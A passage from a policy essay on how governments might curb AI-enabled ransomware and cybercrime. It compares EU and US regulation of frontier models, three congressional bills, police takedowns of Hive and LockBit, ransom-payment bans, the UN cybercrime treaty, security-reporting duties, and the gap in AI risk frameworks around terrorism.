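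The nearest precedent is the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened its first formal case under that law in December 2023, against the social network X, and fined the company two years later. Open-weight models have recently caught up with frontier models in four to eight months, so a two-year case would end long after criminals could download an equivalent model. An order to withdraw a model could take effect much sooner, but it wouldn't remove copies already downloaded. The AI Office is also short of staff. Christoph cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising these models by 2030.

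### Voluntary promises in Washington

The United States has no comparable federal law. At the end of September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. In October the government's new AI task force told developers to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

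The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January, and aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An audit could still expose a weakness that a company had missed or ignored. The main objection is that the accord is voluntary, so a company can break it without breaking the law, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making it binding.

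The US government also examines some models before their release. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give early versions to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation for evaluation (GigaLaw, *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*). An executive order of 2 June led to a wider but confidential framework for such reviews. In September a group of policy advocates asked President Trump to publish it (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). Until he does, outsiders cannot tell which tests a model must pass or whether they are the same for every company. The government has also used compulsion once, when it restricted two Anthropic models in June on doubtful legal grounds.

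### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would replace voluntary commitments with law. All three would create a regulator in the US Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Distinctive feature | Position in early December 2026 |
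|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Revised bill, without its original Republican co-leader |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release | New Senate bill, with no Republican backer |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, and liability for unintended actions by models | Discussion draft, with one Republican backer |

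MONITOR would control access most directly, because a regulator could refuse to approve a model with weak safeguards. SAFE would reach further into the companies' internal operations and could limit how fast a model's capabilities grow. The office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs also promises civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

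SAFE's emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of its provisions would start 18 months after passage. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those provisions would start in mid-2028, about a year after an open-weight model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra might appear.

Congress is unlikely to move that fast. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but by 17 September none had reached the floor of the House of Representatives (Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

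*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But with 56 of 100 senators, Democrats would need four Republicans to end a filibuster, and many more to override a presidential veto. Lau and colleagues think the states may act sooner. The original FRONTIER Act was meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026), but none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

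### What police operations have achieved

Police can make extortion less profitable, whereas regulating models leaves criminals' motives unchanged. In July 2022, two months after the Hive gang attacked Costa Rica's hospital system, the FBI secretly got into Hive's network. Over the next six months it gave decryption keys to more than 300 victims under attack, who together faced ransom demands of about $130 million. American and European police then seized the gang's servers. Some victims would have refused to pay anyway, but a key could still help them recover sooner.

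The operation against LockBit, then the most active ransomware gang, also damaged its reputation. In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency, the FBI and other police forces seized LockBit's servers and used its own website to reveal that it had kept data from victims who had paid to have it deleted. This gave future victims a good reason not to pay for deletion. In May the police named the gang's alleged leader, a Russian called Dmitry Khoroshev, and the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on him.

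LockBit opened a new website within a week. But by May, its monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73 per cent and its active partners from 194 to 69, according to the National Crime Agency. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that payments to LockBit fell by about 79 per cent in the second half of 2024.

The effect on ransomware as a whole is less clear. Chainalysis estimated that payments to all gangs fell by 35 per cent in 2024, from $1.25 billion to $814 million. It later raised the 2024 figure, so the real fall was probably smaller. Police seized LockBit's servers in February, but payments in the first half of the year were still slightly higher than a year earlier. Other causes may also have contributed to the fall over the full year, since another large gang, ALPHV, shut down in March and more victims were refusing to pay.

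Ransom payments fell, but attacks did not. Gangs named more victims on their websites in 2024 than in any earlier year. The police shrank LockBit and may have reduced ransomware gangs' total income, but other gangs took over much of LockBit's work. LockBit released a new version of its ransomware in September 2025.

AI may make police takedowns of ransomware groups less effective. Police hurt LockBit partly by making its partners distrust it, but that tactic doesn't work against a criminal who works alone with an open-weight model. He still has to turn stolen cryptocurrency into money he can spend, so police may catch more such criminals by watching currency exchanges than by seizing websites. Takedowns can also provoke retaliation. ALPHV, for example, dropped its rule against attacking hospitals after the FBI seized its websites.

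### Sanctions and bans on ransom payments

Sanctions can make it illegal to pay a particular gang. The United States sanctioned Evil Corp in December 2019, and an American victim that pays a sanctioned group can face a penalty even if it didn't know who was behind the attack. Evil Corp responded by changing the names of its ransomware and later used LockBit's. This response suggests that the sanctions hurt the gang, but it also shows how a gang can get round them.

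Some governments restrict ransom payments regardless of who the attacker is. Florida and North Carolina forbid their public bodies to pay ransoms. In July 2025 the British government announced plans to ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, and to make other businesses tell the authorities before paying. Australia lets businesses pay, but since May 2025 it has required all but the smallest to report any payment.

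Supporters of a ban on ransom payments argue that each payment finances the next attack, so victims as a group would do better if none of them paid. The main objection is that a ban would hurt a hospital without usable backups while mostly helping others. A ban also does not stop gangs from attacking the organizations it covers to see whether they will pay. In 2024 a gang called RansomHub published data that it said came from Florida's health department after the state did not pay.

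A partial ban on ransom payments is less effective when attacks are cheaper. Suppose an attack costs a gang $50,000 and each victim who pays gives it $500,000. The gang breaks even if one victim in ten pays. If AI agents cut the cost to $5,000, it breaks even if one in a hundred pays. A ban that reduced the share of victims who pay from 30 to 10 per cent would leave the gang with no profit at the old cost, but with an average of $45,000 per attack at the new one. A ban also wouldn't deter attackers who don't want a ransom.

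### States that shelter criminals

Many gang leaders live where foreign police cannot arrest them. After the Colonial Pipeline shutdown, President Biden pressed Russian President Vladimir Putin to act against ransomware gangs. In January 2022 Russian security officers arrested 14 alleged members of the REvil gang, including a man whom American officials blamed for the Colonial attack. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and cooperation broke down. The arrests showed that a state sheltering criminals can act quickly when it wants to, but its willingness can depend on events unrelated to crime.

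The United Nations adopted a convention on cybercrime in December 2024, and about 70 states signed it after it opened in October 2025. It takes effect 90 days after 40 states have ratified it. Members must make hacking a crime, help each other collect electronic evidence and keep a contact point open around the clock. This could help when police in one country need records held in another, especially if neither country belongs to the older Budapest Convention. But the treaty would not require Russia to extradite its own citizens, which the Russian constitution forbids.

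Human rights groups' more basic objection is that the convention lets states ask each other for evidence about any crime punishable by at least four years in prison, and in some countries that includes criticising the government. States can refuse requests they consider political, but a government that dislikes the same critics may comply.

Governments have agreed on even less about AI models themselves. All G20 members have endorsed the Carolina Principles, a US-backed framework for AI regulation. The principles are not binding, and they discourage new regulatory agencies, which all three proposals in Congress would create.

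### Security duties and incident reports

Governments can reduce the damage from attacks even if they can't catch the attackers. The EU's NIS2 directive requires essential services such as power, water and healthcare to manage cyber risks, warn the authorities of a serious incident within 24 hours, and send a fuller report within 72. Member states had to put these rules into national law by October 2024, though many were late.

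The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers the makers of software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. From December 2027, they must not sell products with known exploitable flaws and must normally provide security updates for at least five years. The law largely exempts volunteers who give their code away, but companies that build products with that code must check it, which gives them a reason to help the overworked maintainers they depend on.

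There is some evidence that basic security standards help. The British government reports that organisations with the controls in its Cyber Essentials scheme make 92 per cent fewer cyber insurance claims. Careful organisations are more likely to join, so the scheme itself probably accounts for only part of the difference. Small organisations may also struggle to afford compliance. A water utility with two technicians may spend its time on paperwork instead of repairs unless the government pays for extra staff.

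Reporting rules could also fill some gaps in the evidence about AI. Officials published no totals for this autumn's attacks. If victims used the same form, governments could see whether attacks were becoming more frequent or more severe. Victims would have to state whether the intruder came through a supplier, because otherwise a single break-in could be counted many times. A 2022 American law will require critical infrastructure operators to report major incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, once its detailed rules take effect.

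Early reports are risky because an official database of unpatched flaws would be a valuable target. Before the Cyber Resilience Act passed, security experts warned that spies might steal the reports or that governments might use them for surveillance. Sharing less detail until a patch exists would reduce this risk but give other defenders less to work with. In the United States, the June executive order also directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to work with industry to find and fix flaws, CGTN (2026) reported. Companies take part voluntarily.

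### Testing banks and helping poorer countries

In 2024 the European Central Bank tested how 109 banks would recover from an attack that got past their defences and damaged their main databases, and asked 28 of them to carry out a real recovery exercise. Testing recovery is useful because AI may make some break-ins unavoidable. But if each bank fills in its own answers, the results may not show that, say, 20 of them depend on the same supplier.

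Adrian recommends mapping dependencies across the whole financial system, setting minimum standards for key suppliers and rehearsing attacks that use AI. EU law already lets supervisors oversee critical technology suppliers and requires important financial firms to undergo realistic attack tests. Exercises can reveal that a backup does not work while there is time to fix it, but they cannot measure the chance of a crisis, and a bank may prepare well for one scenario and badly for the next.

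Poorer countries need money and people as well as exercises. Adrian suggests that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) can help them find weaknesses, share experience and train staff. After the Conti attack, the United States promised Costa Rica $25 million to strengthen its cyber defences. Such aid depends on the donor's budget and politics, and trained staff may leave for better-paid jobs. But the aid costs little compared with a national emergency, and it gives richer countries partners who can preserve evidence when gangs attack victims in several places.

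### The terrorism gap

Almost none of these measures treats terrorism as a separate AI risk. The EU's code of practice for AI developers lists weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation as risks. Britain's AI Security Institute studies criminal misuse. The American standards agency's AI risk framework does not mention terrorism. Heath found the same gap in the main risk frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though OpenAI's mentions terrorists as possible users of chemical, biological and other weapons.

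Developers forbid terrorist use of their models and test some responses to extremist requests. OpenAI included extremism in its content tests for GPT-5.5, and Anthropic used it as a test scenario for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Heath complains that these efforts are separate from the frameworks companies use to identify their most serious risks. A proposed US law would require intelligence officials to report to Congress on terrorists' use of AI every year for six years, but it would not make developers test or change anything.

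The case for a dedicated category is that a terrorist group may use AI for recruitment, fundraising, planning and hacking together, so a developer that checks each ability separately could judge each tolerable and miss what the group can do with all of them. A category would also make somebody responsible for collecting evidence. Heath proposes regular tests with terrorism experts and a permanent system for sharing intelligence between governments and developers. War on the Rocks has also published a case for governments sharing national-security intelligence with AI companies. Heath has a professional interest, since he runs a company that turns AI tests into governance advice and also tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic.

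The opposing argument is that the existing categories already cover the most dangerous abilities. If a model cannot help anyone disable a power station, it cannot help a terrorist do so, and safeguards against such attacks do not depend on identifying the user's ideology. Heath acknowledges that some scholars think the danger from terrorists' use of AI is overstated. Governments also disagree about who is a terrorist. Russia put Meta on its list of terrorists and extremists in 2022, so a developer that accepted every government's list could end up enforcing political censorship.

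For cyber attacks, adding a terrorist profile to the existing category would probably help more than creating a new category. Developers could test whether a small, patient group with little money could use a model to cause disruption, even if it had no way to profit. If they also published what banned users linked to terrorist groups had asked for, they would address much of Heath's concern about missing evidence without creating a second set of safeguards for the same ability.

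### What the measures cost

Looking for terrorists among ordinary users would require a lot of surveillance. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning attacks. A monitoring system that flagged 90 of them and one in 10,000 of the other users would produce about 10,000 false suspects. If the company passed every name to the police, innocent people would face investigation and the police might miss the 90 who were planning attacks. Independent review and strict limits on how long companies keep records would reduce the harm, but would also slow investigations.

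Rules aimed at criminals can also burden defenders and security researchers. If a licensing law led developers to block anything that might worry the regulator, defenders and researchers could face more refusals like those Hugging Face's staff met. Legal protection for good-faith research would help, but researchers in countries without it would still be at risk.

Rules can also concentrate power in a few firms. If testing and audits cost $5 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue spends 0.01 per cent of its revenue on them, while one with $20 million spends 25 per cent. The original FRONTIER Act tried to avoid this by setting lighter duties for smaller developers. Adrian warns against policies that favour a small set of approved AI providers, because many banks would then depend on the same ones and could fail together. Trusted access also concentrates power if only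 two or three companies decide who gets the best defensive tools.

Rules on AI developers do not depend on criminals obeying them, so the objection that criminals will ignore any law on AI is only partly right. But the rules do depend on every developer of an equally capable model following them. If one company publishes such a model's weights without a delay, criminals can use it immediately, while customers of regulated companies must still complete paperwork. Police work, tested backups and security duties for essential services can help whichever model an attacker used.
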